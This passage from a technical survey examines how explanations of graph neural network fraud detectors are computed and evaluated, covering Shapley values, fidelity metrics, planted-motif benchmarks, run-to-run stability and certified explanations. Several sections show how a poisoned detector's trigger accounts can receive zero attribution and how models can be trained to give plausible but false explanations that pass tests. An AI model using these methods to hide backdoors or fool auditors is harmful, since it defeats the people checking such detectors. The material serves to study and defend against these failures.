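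Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question narrowly and then running the model to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, and that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at random points would detect a sensitive feature about 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once would take roughly 20,000 runs. To find out whether a detector would still flag a network without one particular account, the investigator only has to remove the account and run the detector once, although the answer still depends on how the account is removed.

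*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when models use the same data differently, no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose a detector relies on the dollar column, and an equally accurate retrained version relies on the euro column. A faithful ranking would have to reverse after retraining, so a stable one must be wrong about one of the versions. The only other option is to leave the two columns unranked. For two accounts that behave almost identically, a tie may likewise be the most accurate result an investigator can get.

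### Networks cut in two

Filling in or removing absent players is especially troublesome on graphs because an incomplete coalition can split into disconnected pieces. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with an NO₂ group attached to one of them. A coalition that lacks only that carbon consists of an open chain of five carbons and a separate NO₂ group. For a classifier trained on whole molecules, this graph is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the classifier's output could be almost anything.

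Coalitions in long chains are usually disconnected. If ten accounts in a chain of transfers join in random order and the explainer deletes those that have not yet joined, the accounts already present are in separate pieces about three times in four when the next one joins.

A detector's outputs on disconnected networks can change the ranking. Suppose money goes from a to b to c, and two detectors both output 0.9 for the whole chain and 0 for any smaller connected part. The detectors agree on every connected network, and all of the bank's networks are connected, so no test on its data can distinguish them. They differ only when b is absent and a and c are left as separate accounts.

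| Output for a and c without b | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b | Shapley value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the second detector, the intermediary drops to last place because of an output for a network that the bank will never see. Both sets of values satisfy all the axioms.

Explainers can avoid cutting the network, but each way of doing so adds another assumption. Keeping the links and overwriting the features of absent nodes preserves the structure but mixes real accounts with artificial ones. Duval and Malliaros restore the path to a distant node through nodes with average features, but an average account may not resemble any real one. For example, if half of all accounts pass on everything within a day and the other half pass on nothing, the average account passes on half.

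A conditional value function would fill the gap with plausible accounts, which requires a second model of what the missing part of a network usually looks like. Kumar and colleagues point out that exact values would require a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features. In practice the explainer has to approximate these distributions, and approximation errors affect the scores. The explainer may also give credit to accounts that the detector ignores but that help predict other accounts.

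An investigator can at least compute the scores with two different ways of representing absent nodes. If an account ranks high with both, its rank is less likely to be an artifact of one kind of artificial network, although both could mislead in the same way. Tests that evaluate explanations by deleting nodes also create artificial networks, so they have the same problem.

### From a high score to tampering

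An investigator needs further premises to infer that a node with a high score is anomalous, and additional ones to infer that someone has tampered with an anomalous node.

Every network has a top-ranked node, even if nothing is wrong. Suppose a bank explains 1,000 training networks and lists the top account in each. An attacker has altered 20 of the networks, and the explainer ranks a planted account first in all 20. The list still contains 980 accounts that nobody planted. Keeping only the large scores may not shorten the list much, because the efficiency axiom makes the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. An ordinary network must therefore have large scores somewhere if its output is far from the baseline. The investigator needs to know how high the top scores usually are in comparable clean networks.

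To conclude that a high-scoring node is anomalous, the investigator also has to know that the explained output measures abnormality and that the baseline represents what is normal. A classifier's probability of "legitimate" doesn't measure abnormality. If regular salary payments lead the classifier to label a network legitimate, the employer's account may rank first because it is so ordinary. Even when the output is an anomaly score, the cause may be outside the high-scoring node. An unusual neighbour can raise the node's reconstruction error, and activity around the node can raise its Grad-CAM score.

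Inferring tampering from an anomaly requires an assumption about where irregularities come from. Suppose 1 per cent of accounts are irregular for ordinary reasons, and an attacker has altered another one in 10,000. Even if every altered account is irregular, only about one irregular account in a hundred is the attacker's work. Information about the data's history could change these odds, but the attribution can't provide it, because an attack and ordinary business can produce the same training data, and so the same model and scores.

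A low score doesn't rule out tampering either. Suppose a poisoned detector outputs max(0, e − t), where e is the evidence of laundering and t is 1 if the attacker's four accounts are present. In a clean-label training network the customer is legitimate, so e is 0. The output is then 0 with or without the four accounts, so the dummy axiom guarantees that even an exact explainer gives them a score of zero.

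The four accounts affect the output only in a launderer's network. If e is 1 there and the four accounts count as one player, they get a score of −0.5 and the evidence of laundering gets +0.5. The output is still 0, so an investigator who explains only the networks that raise an alarm would never see these scores. An investigator who looks only at positive scores would overlook the four accounts.

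If we explain e − t before the detector replaces negative values with zero, the pattern becomes visible in both networks, with a score of −1 in each. But if the detector also subtracts 1 for a regular salary payment, that payment scores −1 too, and the score doesn't show which of the two an attacker planted.

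## Tests in which the right explanation is known

A researcher can test an explainer by building the right answer into the data. In most such tests, a motif (a small fixed pattern of nodes and links) determines the label. The researcher trains a GNN on graphs that contain the motif and checks whether the explainer highlights it. The task resembles the search for a backdoor trigger, but it is easier in that the motif is usually the only evidence for the label, whereas a clean-label trigger sits in a network that also contains genuine evidence for the same label.

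### Planted motifs

Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes, an early test of this kind, for GNNExplainer. According to *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), it attaches 80 "houses" to a base graph of 300 nodes, and the links inside the houses count as the right explanation. Each house is a square of four nodes with a fifth node as its roof. Luo and colleagues later built BA-2Motifs, in which every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes and is labelled according to which one it contains.

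*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argues that graphs suit such tests because a simple rule, such as "contains a benzene ring", can supply both the label and the atoms responsible for it. True attributions are hard to obtain for image and text models, so researchers mostly judged explanations of those models by eye.

These benchmarks let researchers compare explainers by a single number. That number measures agreement with the rule that produced the labels, but the model may have learned a different rule.

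### Other routes to the right label

The two motifs in BA-2Motifs are a ring of five nodes and a house, which is the same ring with one extra link across it. A GNN could tell them apart in several ways. It could detect the triangle in the house's roof. If all the base graphs have the same number of links, it could also count the links in the whole graph and predict "house" when there is one more than in a graph with the plain ring.

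Both rules classify every graph correctly, but under the counting rule, a link in the base graph contributes as much as a link in the house. An explainer that highlights the house would then get a perfect score for a wrong explanation, while one that correctly spreads its scores over all the links would appear no better than chance. A model that detects triangles may also classify a graph as "ring" only because it detects none, in which case no part of the ring explains the prediction.

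Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made the general objection in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and built three benchmarks. In one of them, a few nodes of a random graph are "infected", and the right explanation for another node is the path that connects it to an infected one. A model can hardly work out how far away the infection is without that path. A node with two equally short paths has two right explanations, so a fair test has to leave such nodes out or accept either path. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists the explainers in the 2021 study as plain gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, so that study didn't test Grad-CAM or a Shapley-value method.

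*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark in which a model cannot predict the label by counting nodes or motifs. Every graph contains two house motifs, and the label depends on whether they are close together or far apart. A GNN with two layers reached only 62 per cent accuracy, while one with five layers reached 100 per cent. We would expect this if the model had to carry information along the path between the houses, so the result is at least some evidence that it used the links that count as the right explanation.

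Most datasets lack such evidence. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, notes that it is often unclear whether a model used the supposed ground truth. It was similarly unclear whether the vulnerability detectors in the earlier study used the faulty lines of code.

### Models with a known computation

Researchers can write the model by hand so that its computation is known too. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* does this for node classification with three types of transparent classifier. It proves that the features that can change a classification are exactly those the classifiers' designers defined as important. An explainer that misses these features is therefore wrong about the model, regardless of the data.

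*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions* (2025) applies the idea to links, using a GNN whose important links are known. No explainer tested always identified the most important ones. Some failures came from numerical instability, and rescaling the model's weights reduced that instability.

The two-round model of the five accounts is a small example of such a test. Grad-CAM on the input features failed it by ranking C above D, although D contributes more to E's value. Failure on such a simple model is a serious fault, but success is weaker evidence, because an explainer that handles a few hand-written rules may not handle the many more nonlinear steps in a trained detector.

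### Randomising the model

The model-randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, and it doesn't require a known answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for image heat-maps. The tester computes the attributions, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, computes the attributions again and compares the two sets. If they are nearly the same, the attributions mostly reflect the input or the architecture. In a gradual version, the tester randomises one layer at a time, starting at the output.

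Nekka and colleagues ran this test on their explainer of suspicious messages and found a correlation of 0.27. It is hard to say how worrying that is, because some agreement is unavoidable on a graph. In the five-account network, A and B are too far from E to affect its value, whatever the weights are, so a perfectly faithful explainer gives them zero for both the trained model and the random one. Hubs also tend to have a large effect in both. A fairer comparison would include only the nodes close enough to affect the result, and use several random models to measure how much agreement the graph alone produces.

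The test can only count against an explainer. One that drew its scores at random for each model would pass it easily.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used a related but milder test, in which they gradually made the model worse and checked whether its explanations matched the right explanation less well. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) object that this scores the model and the explainer separately, so both scores could fall even if the model never relied on the highlighted nodes.

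### Fidelity+ and fidelity−

To test explanations of a trained detector on real data without a known answer, researchers usually change the graph and measure how the output changes. Fidelity+ is the change in the output after removing the explanatory subgraph, and fidelity− is the change after keeping only that subgraph. A good explanation has a high fidelity+, because the output depends on the subgraph, and a low fidelity−, because the subgraph alone nearly reproduces the output.

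The detector from the Shapley section outputs 0.9 if accounts a and b are both present, 0.1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. It ignores c. A second detector outputs 1 if at least one of a and b is present. The table gives the scores of several highlights when all three accounts are in the network.

| Detector | Highlight | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
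| Needs both | a, b | 0.9 | 0 |
| Needs both | a, b, c | 0.9 | 0 |
| Needs either | a | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either | a, b | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a is necessary but not sufficient for the high score, while in the fourth row it is sufficient but not necessary. The third row has the same scores as the second, although c does not affect the output.

Anyone comparing published results has to check the formulas, because authors swap the names. Azzolin and colleagues treat fidelity+ as a measure of necessity and fidelity− as one of sufficiency, which fits the definitions above. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) note that fidelity+ is also called sufficiency. Some papers report one minus fidelity−, so that higher is better, and call it faithfulness.

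### Graphs the model has never seen

Both measures run the model on graphs with parts removed, which can be out of distribution, like the broken molecules in the discussion of coalitions. A large fidelity+ may then mean that the highlighted links mattered, or only that the model wasn't trained on anything like the remaining graph. Proszewska and Siddharth reviewed the evaluation criteria of 19 earlier papers. By their count, 16 measured what they call sufficiency, and 14 of those didn't account for this problem.

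In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) scored the faithfulness of three artificial explainers on datasets with annotated answers. "Truth" returns the annotated links, "Inverse" returns all the others, and "Random" returns random scores. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on all but one of these datasets. Inverse scored best of all methods on a set of digit images, and Random scored best on BA-2Motifs. The model also misclassified fragments of mutagenic molecules that a chemist would consider the right explanation, because its internal vectors for them lay closer to those of harmless molecules than to those of mutagenic ones.

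Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that it adapts to the missing links. They delete the highest-ranked 10 per cent of links from every training and test graph, fine-tune the model on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They then repeat this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. The GInX score is one minus the accuracy, so it is high if the explainer found links that are necessary for accurate predictions. The idea comes from earlier work on images, in which researchers retrained the model after each removal.

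The procedure was checked on graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three artificial explainers, even for Inverse, which removes uninformative links first. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed constant for Inverse and dropped sharply for Truth.

Amara and colleagues then applied the test to real explainers and found that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients removed fewer informative links than random choice did. But on every dataset except Benzene, a set of molecules, removing random links lowered accuracy about as much as removing the annotated links, which are the right answer, so the test can't tell us much about a method that scores below chance. Benzene was also the only dataset on which the gradient methods weren't among the worst. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer, which it lists among the methods no better than random and later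 among those that perform well on the same score. Amara and colleagues also tested SubgraphX, but their conclusions don't say whether it did well or badly.

Fine-tuning has its own drawback, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a detector relies on account a, and account b carries the same information. An explainer that names a is right. But if the tester deletes a from every network and fine-tunes the model, the model learns to use b, its accuracy doesn't fall, and a looks unimportant. This kind of redundancy seems to be common. After Amara and colleagues randomly deleted half of the links in a set of molecules and fine-tuned the model, it still classified 85 per cent of them correctly. The GInX score measures how much irreplaceable information the highlighted links contain, whereas an investigator may want to know why the existing detector flagged an account.

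*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), turns an explainer's output into one representative subgraph for a whole dataset and trains a new model that has to ignore everything else. The score is the improvement in accuracy on graphs unlike those in training, such as heavier molecules. Correct annotations improved accuracy by up to about 10 per cent. Multiplying each input by its gradient reduced accuracy under two of the shifts on molecules, and many explainers scored exactly zero on graphs with planted triangles. Zhang and colleagues attribute those zeros mostly to their own procedure, which often shrank the representative subgraph to a chain of three nodes, a pattern that occurs nearly everywhere in such graphs. Like the tests with planted motifs, this score rewards an explainer for finding the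 true cause of the label, even if the explained model used something else.

Robust fidelity is a repair that needs less computation, leaves the model unchanged and damages the graph less. It repeatedly deletes a random part of either the highlighted links or the others, and averages the change in output. If each highlighted link has a 30 per cent chance of deletion, a highlight of ten links loses three on average, and the rest of the graph stays intact. The altered graphs are closer to the training data, although they can still contain broken rings or severed chains. A variant called F-Fidelity also fine-tunes the model.

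### What removing an edge means

Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "remove an edge". Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the number of edges. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets the message sent along it to zero.

The difference can reverse the sign of an effect. In the first round of message passing among the five accounts, C's new value is half its old value (0.9) plus half the average of the values of A, B and D (0.1, 0.2 and 0.8).

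| Treatment of the links from A and B | Neighbours' average | C's new value |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Deleted | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Messages suppressed | 0.27 | 0.58 |

If the two links are deleted, D is C's only neighbour, so its message counts in full. If they are suppressed, the model still divides by three. The links therefore seem to lower C's value when tested by deletion, but to raise it when tested by suppression.

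Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations agree if a model adds up its messages with fixed weights. GIN, a common type of GNN, does this, and its outputs under the two operations were the same on all nine datasets, apart from rounding error. The operations can disagree in models that adjust the weights to the number of neighbours or use attention, as many detectors do.

An explainer also has to choose one of the two operations to compute its scores. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the links for each model, one per operation. They tested both rankings under both operations by measuring how far the class score fell as they removed the top-ranked links. They did this for 11 combinations of a dataset with one of the two affected types of GNN. In 10 of them, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on the operation used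 in the test. In 9, each ranking did better than the other under the operation used to build it.

A benchmark can therefore reward an explainer for sharing the benchmark's definition of removal. For example, a popular implementation of GNNExplainer suppresses messages, so a deletion test measures a different effect from the one the explainer estimated. But when Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of GNNExplainer, each version did better under its own operation in only 4 of the 11 combinations. They call this part exploratory because repeated runs often produced quite different rankings.

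They don't claim that either operation is correct. An investigator can use deletion to ask whether the detector would still have flagged an account if a transfer had never happened, or suppression to ask how much the message along that link contributed to the score the detector actually gave. Their models all classified whole graphs, mostly synthetic ones or molecules, so it is unclear how large the difference would be on a transaction network.

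### Metrics that disagree

Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem extends beyond single edges. Faithfulness metrics differ in what they change (all of the irrelevant links, a random part of them, or only the node features) and in how they measure the model's response. They proved that an explanation can score very well under one choice of changes and very badly under another, depending on the model and the graph. Reporting that an explanation is 90 per cent faithful therefore tells readers very little unless the metric and its settings are also given.

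The practical evidence in the paper is weaker than the theorem. On one synthetic dataset, two ways of measuring sufficiency ranked two models in opposite orders. The first gave the models 81 and 78 per cent, and the second gave them 82 and 84. The gaps between the models are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal could be chance. The change in the second model's score, from 78 to 84, is harder to attribute to chance.

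The other finding is that fidelity+ does not penalise highlights for being too large. In the fidelity table, adding the irrelevant account c to the highlight did not worsen the score. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this is true of fidelity+ in general, and that deleting links at random does not fix it. If each highlighted link has a 30 per cent chance of deletion, the one link that matters is deleted 30 per cent of the time, whether the highlight contains 2 links or 200.

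A proposed alternative to robust fidelity+ deletes a fixed number of links from the highlight. If one link is deleted, a highlight containing only the one relevant link always loses it, while a highlight that also contains 19 irrelevant links loses it only one time in twenty. In a test on a model that explains its own predictions, the highlight was expanded from the top 30 per cent of links to the top 90 per cent. Robust fidelity+ rose only from 18 to 21 per cent, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34 per cent. A metric that does not penalise irrelevant links is a poor choice when the highlight will be used as a list of suspects.

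A perfect score isn't a sensible goal either. If a GNN gives different inputs different outputs, as designers often want, every node within reach has some effect on the result. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation is then the whole region that can influence the prediction. Any useful highlight leaves out small effects, so someone has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

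### Explanations known to be false

The metrics also need testing. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) checked its measures of necessity and sufficiency against planted motifs and found that the measures ranked explainers in much the same order as the motifs did. This supports the measures only if the models used the motifs. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics more directly, by giving them explanations that were certainly wrong and counting how many each metric rejected.

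The false explanations come from self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. These explanations can be unfaithful even though the design seems to guarantee faithfulness. The extractor reads the whole graph, so it can predict the label itself and encode the prediction in its choice of subgraph.

For example, each graph in one of their datasets contains red and blue nodes, and the label records whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also has one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes and selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to map violet and green to labels. Accuracy is perfect, even though the explanation never contains a red or blue node.

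Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of self-explainable GNN to behave like this on four datasets. In most cases accuracy suffered little or not at all. They then computed the rejection ratio of each metric. For a metric of sufficiency, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\;\max_{G'\in I}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(G')\neq f(G)\}$$

$D$ is the set of graphs $G$ with their explanations $R$, $f$ is the predicted class, and $I$ is the set of altered graphs that the metric allows. A metric rejects an explanation if at least one permitted change outside it alters the predicted class. A necessity metric instead rejects an explanation if some permitted change to the explanation leaves the class the same. Each metric was limited to 50 changes per graph. Since all the explanations are false, each metric should reject 100 per cent of them.

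The next table gives the range across the three model types. "Swap" replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph. EST is a metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digit images | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 4–5 | 21–70 | 99 | 94–97 |
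| Sentences | 9–44 | 8–51 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

On the molecules, fidelity+ accepted about 95 per cent of the false explanations. The classifier reads its code from the selected atoms, so removing those atoms nearly always changes the prediction and makes them look necessary. Swapping worked very well on two datasets and failed almost completely on the other two, so good results on one kind of data don't guarantee good results on another.

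Fidelity− fails for a different reason. Suppose a graph has five red nodes, three blue nodes and one green node. The extractor selects the green node, and the model predicts a red majority. Fidelity− deletes everything except the green node, which leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie like a red majority, so the prediction does not change and the green node counts as sufficient. Removing only three red nodes would have revealed the error, because blue would then be ahead.

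EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, looks for such cases. It considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation and is itself part of the original graph, and takes the largest change in output, measured by some distance $d$:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

In practice, the metric uses a limited random sample of these graphs. It was the most reliable overall, but it still missed about half of the false explanations on the coloured nodes and, for one type of model, on the sentences. With more attempts per graph, its rejection ratio rose to about 65 per cent.

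A metric that rejected every explanation would score 100 per cent in this benchmark, so it also matters whether a metric accepts good ones. Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models without manipulation. On the digit images, EST rejected only 2 per cent of the explanations from one model, which did highlight the digits. It rejected over 99 per cent of those from another, which highlighted background pixels although it classified 87 per cent of the images correctly. A model can therefore develop such a code without an attacker. EST can still reject a good explanation because an altered graph is out of distribution, a risk that Azzolin and colleagues accept deliberately. It also can't detect padding. One model explained each sentence by highlighting all of it, and EST rejected none of those explanations.

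In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations close to human annotations while also relying on other attributes. These models would pass a test that compares their explanations with the annotations. When a detector and its explanations come from the same supplier, an investigator therefore can't treat plausible highlights as evidence that the detector works as it should.

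SHAP and Grad-CAM explain a model that has already been trained, so some of these failures may not carry over to them. Fidelity+ did so badly on the molecules because the extractor passed a code to the classifier through the atoms it selected, and an ordinary GNN has no separate extractor. The benchmark measures how well the metrics work and doesn't directly test SHAP or Grad-CAM. But researchers use the same metrics to judge them, so a high fidelity score for either method is weaker evidence than it appears, especially if it comes from a single metric.

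## How much explanations change between runs and under small edits

An investigator can test a highlight by producing it again, which requires neither a known answer nor a fidelity metric. If the two versions differ, the difference can come from four sources.

| Source of change | What stays the same | Methods that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of coalitions | Model and graph | Sampled Shapley values, including SubgraphX |
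| Random start of the explainer | Model and graph | GNNExplainer, PGExplainer |
| Retraining of the model | Graph | All |
| Edits to the graph | Model | All |

If the model and the graph stay the same, any change in the explanation is noise from the explainer. Retraining the model or editing the graph alters the computation itself, so a faithful explanation may have to change too. In the five-account example, D contributes 0.40 to E's value after two rounds. With one additional transfer from A to E, E would average over two neighbours instead of one. D's contribution would then halve to 0.20, and an explainer that still reported 0.40 would be wrong.

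Grad-CAM uses no sampling or random start, so it gives the same heat-map every time for the same model and graph, apart from rounding error. This repeatability doesn't make the map accurate. In the earlier example, Grad-CAM returned the same map for three different read-outs.

### Sampling error

A sampled Shapley value is the average of a node's marginal contributions to $M$ random coalitions. Its typical error, the standard error, is the standard deviation of those contributions divided by $\sqrt{M}$. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which they reach when half are 0 and half are 1. If all contributions lie in that range, then

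$$\text{standard error} \le \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With 100 samples, the standard error can be as large as 0.05. Suppose two accounts have estimated scores of 0.48 and 0.45. If the explainer draws separate coalitions for each account, the two errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap can reach 0.07, more than twice the gap itself. Even if the true gap were 0.03, a new run could put the accounts in the wrong order about one time in three. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 2,200 samples per account.

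The bound on the standard error doubles if a node can also lower the output, because contributions to a probability can then range from −1 to 1. SubgraphX takes 100 samples per candidate, so its standard error could be as large as 0.1.

The actual error is often smaller, and it depends on how much the accounts interact. In the three-account detector that needs both a and b, a contributes 0.1 or 0.8 with equal probability, so 100 samples give a standard error of 0.035. In the detector that adds 0.45 for each account, a always contributes 0.45, so one sample is enough. Sampling is therefore least precise for accounts that matter mainly in combination with others, which may be the ones a fraud investigator is looking for. More samples don't always improve the ranking. Accounts a and b have the same true value, so if one ranks first, it does so by chance.

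Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking reflects more than sampling noise. For the scores of 0.48 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.05, their test gives a p-value of 0.67, so there is little evidence for their order. One version of the test works down from the top of the ranking and stops at the first rank that isn't statistically significant. Another checks whether the right items are in the top group, regardless of order, which is usually enough for a list of suspects.

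Sampling until an ordinary test gives a significant result is invalid, because each new look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore propose two sampling procedures. One uses a test designed for repeated looks, and the other calculates how many more samples the unclear pairs need. Both assume independent errors. Kernel SHAP doesn't quite meet this assumption, because it estimates all scores from the same coalitions, but in their experiments the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative.

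### Random starting points

GNNExplainer starts with random edge weights. Several small subgraphs may preserve a prediction about equally well, so different starts can highlight different subgraphs. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on each of five datasets, three with planted motifs and two of molecules.

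| Dataset | Highlighted edges that match the annotation (%) | Highlighted edges that differ between two runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House | 62.4 | 36.8 |
| Wheel | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Diamond | 36.8 | 64.0 |
| Benzene | 27.6 | 72.6 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 22.6 | 76.9 |

On the molecules, about three-quarters of the highlighted edges changed from one run to another. The two percentages in each row add up to almost exactly 100, which we would expect if the runs mostly agreed on the annotated edges but differed in the other edges they highlighted. Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the agreement can't have been complete, because the accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 percentage points across runs. Still, it is a reason to run GNNExplainer several times and give more weight to the edges that recur.

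PGExplainer seems to vary less between runs than GNNExplainer. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) counted mismatches among the six top-ranked edges across five runs on a synthetic dataset. The average was 4.39 mismatched edges for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Adding a training term that aligns the model's internal vectors reduced these to 2.21 and 0.13.

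Published results don't always show how much explanations vary between runs. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) uses a randomised tree search, but every main curve comes from a single run. The paper estimates the noise separately on 20 graphs per dataset and warns that this gives only its order of magnitude. The number of repeats is unclear, since it is three in the text and five in the table captions.

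### Retrained models

The SHAP results for DyGFormer showed that retraining can change a detector's attributions far more than its performance. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that, on average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important inputs differed between text classifiers trained with different random seeds.

For graphs, the main evidence comes from self-interpretable GNNs, which the previous section called self-explainable models. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten trained versions of each of four designs, including how often an annotated edge scores higher than another edge. For the GAT design, on molecules that may cause mutations, this figure averaged 91.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, compared with only 0.8 for prediction accuracy. Explanations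 from another design, GSAT, varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, attribute such differences to redundancy. If training does little to keep a model's explanations small, they can include edges that the prediction doesn't need, and the random seed affects which ones. The paper proposes an ensemble, which combines the explanations of several separately trained models. With five models, this takes about five times as much computation.

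Combining explanations from an ensemble can also misrepresent the model in use. Suppose the bank's detector relies on the dollar column, and four retrained versions rely on the euro column. The combined explanation will favour euros. That may be a fair description of what models tend to learn from these data, but it is the wrong explanation for an alarm that the bank's own detector raised.

### Applying a model to its own explanation

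A self-interpretable GNN gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, weakens the edge accordingly, and predicts the label from the weakened graph. Putting that graph back into the same model produces a second set of scores, which should agree with the first if the first explanation preserved the evidence behind the prediction. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the scores can change, mostly for unimportant features, and called this self-inconsistency. The change comes from the altered input rather than randomness, since the trained model is fixed.

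In their later paper, Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to message passing. The model computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes, which contain messages from other nodes. Weakening the edges weakens those messages, which changes the vectors and can change the scores.

Tai and colleagues suggest that important edges are usually stable because the model learns to recognise some edges as important and others as unimportant from features that don't depend on their surroundings. The remaining edges get scores that mostly reflect the context. In a test with one design on the house and ring motifs, they compared each edge's change with its neighbours' changes. The scores of unimportant edges followed their surroundings more closely than those of important edges, unless a very strong penalty on large explanations made the important edges unstable too. At that point, accuracy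 had fallen from at least 95 per cent to 81. They say this evidence supports their account but isn't a rigorous causal proof.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changes. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's first and second scores, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\bigl(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while another scores 0.7 and then 0.68. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.69, so the stable edge moves ahead.

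Self-Denoising improved the ranking of annotated edges in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, and added only 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time. The largest improvement was from 83.5 to 87.4 per cent, but several were around a tenth of a point, because the original scores were already close to 100. With two other types of GNN layer, the ranking got slightly worse in a few cases. Results for fidelity− were mixed, which Tai and colleagues attribute partly to the altered edge weights being out of distribution and partly to the metric giving better scores to large explanations.

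The experiments cover four self-interpretable designs (GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT) but not SHAP, Grad-CAM or GNNExplainer. One could rerun those methods on a highlighted subgraph, but an ordinary detector has never been trained on such fragments, so a changed score would be hard to interpret.

Stability is also a poor goal on its own. The earlier 2026 paper proposed training models to be self-consistent. When GAT models were trained this way without an additional penalty on size, the average edge score on the mutation data rose to 99.99 per cent, so the second explanation matched the first because both contained nearly the whole graph. Agreement with the annotations fell from 91.7 to 81.8 per cent. A small, stable explanation can also be wrong. Azzolin and colleagues showed that highlights can be unrelated to how a model infers its labels, and such a model could produce the same kind of highlight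 every time.

### Certified explanations

Small deliberate edits to a graph can change an explanation substantially while the model's prediction stays correct. Li and colleagues propose XGNNCert, which guarantees that part of the explanation survives a limited number of edge changes. It divides the graph, explains each part and combines the explanations by voting.

XGNNCert assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups by a fixed rule based on the node numbers, then builds one subgraph per group. Each subgraph contains the real edges of its own group, plus an edge for every pair in about 30 per cent of the other groups, even if the real graph doesn't link that pair. These added edges are the same for any graph with the same nodes, so adding or deleting one real edge changes only one subgraph, and $M$ edits change at most $M$ subgraphs.

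The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The explainer runs on the subgraphs that received this label. In each one, every edge with a score in the top 30 per cent gets a vote, and the $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation. Since $M$ edits can lower one edge's count by at most $M$ and raise another's by at most $M$, they can't reverse the order of two edges whose counts differ by more than $2M$.

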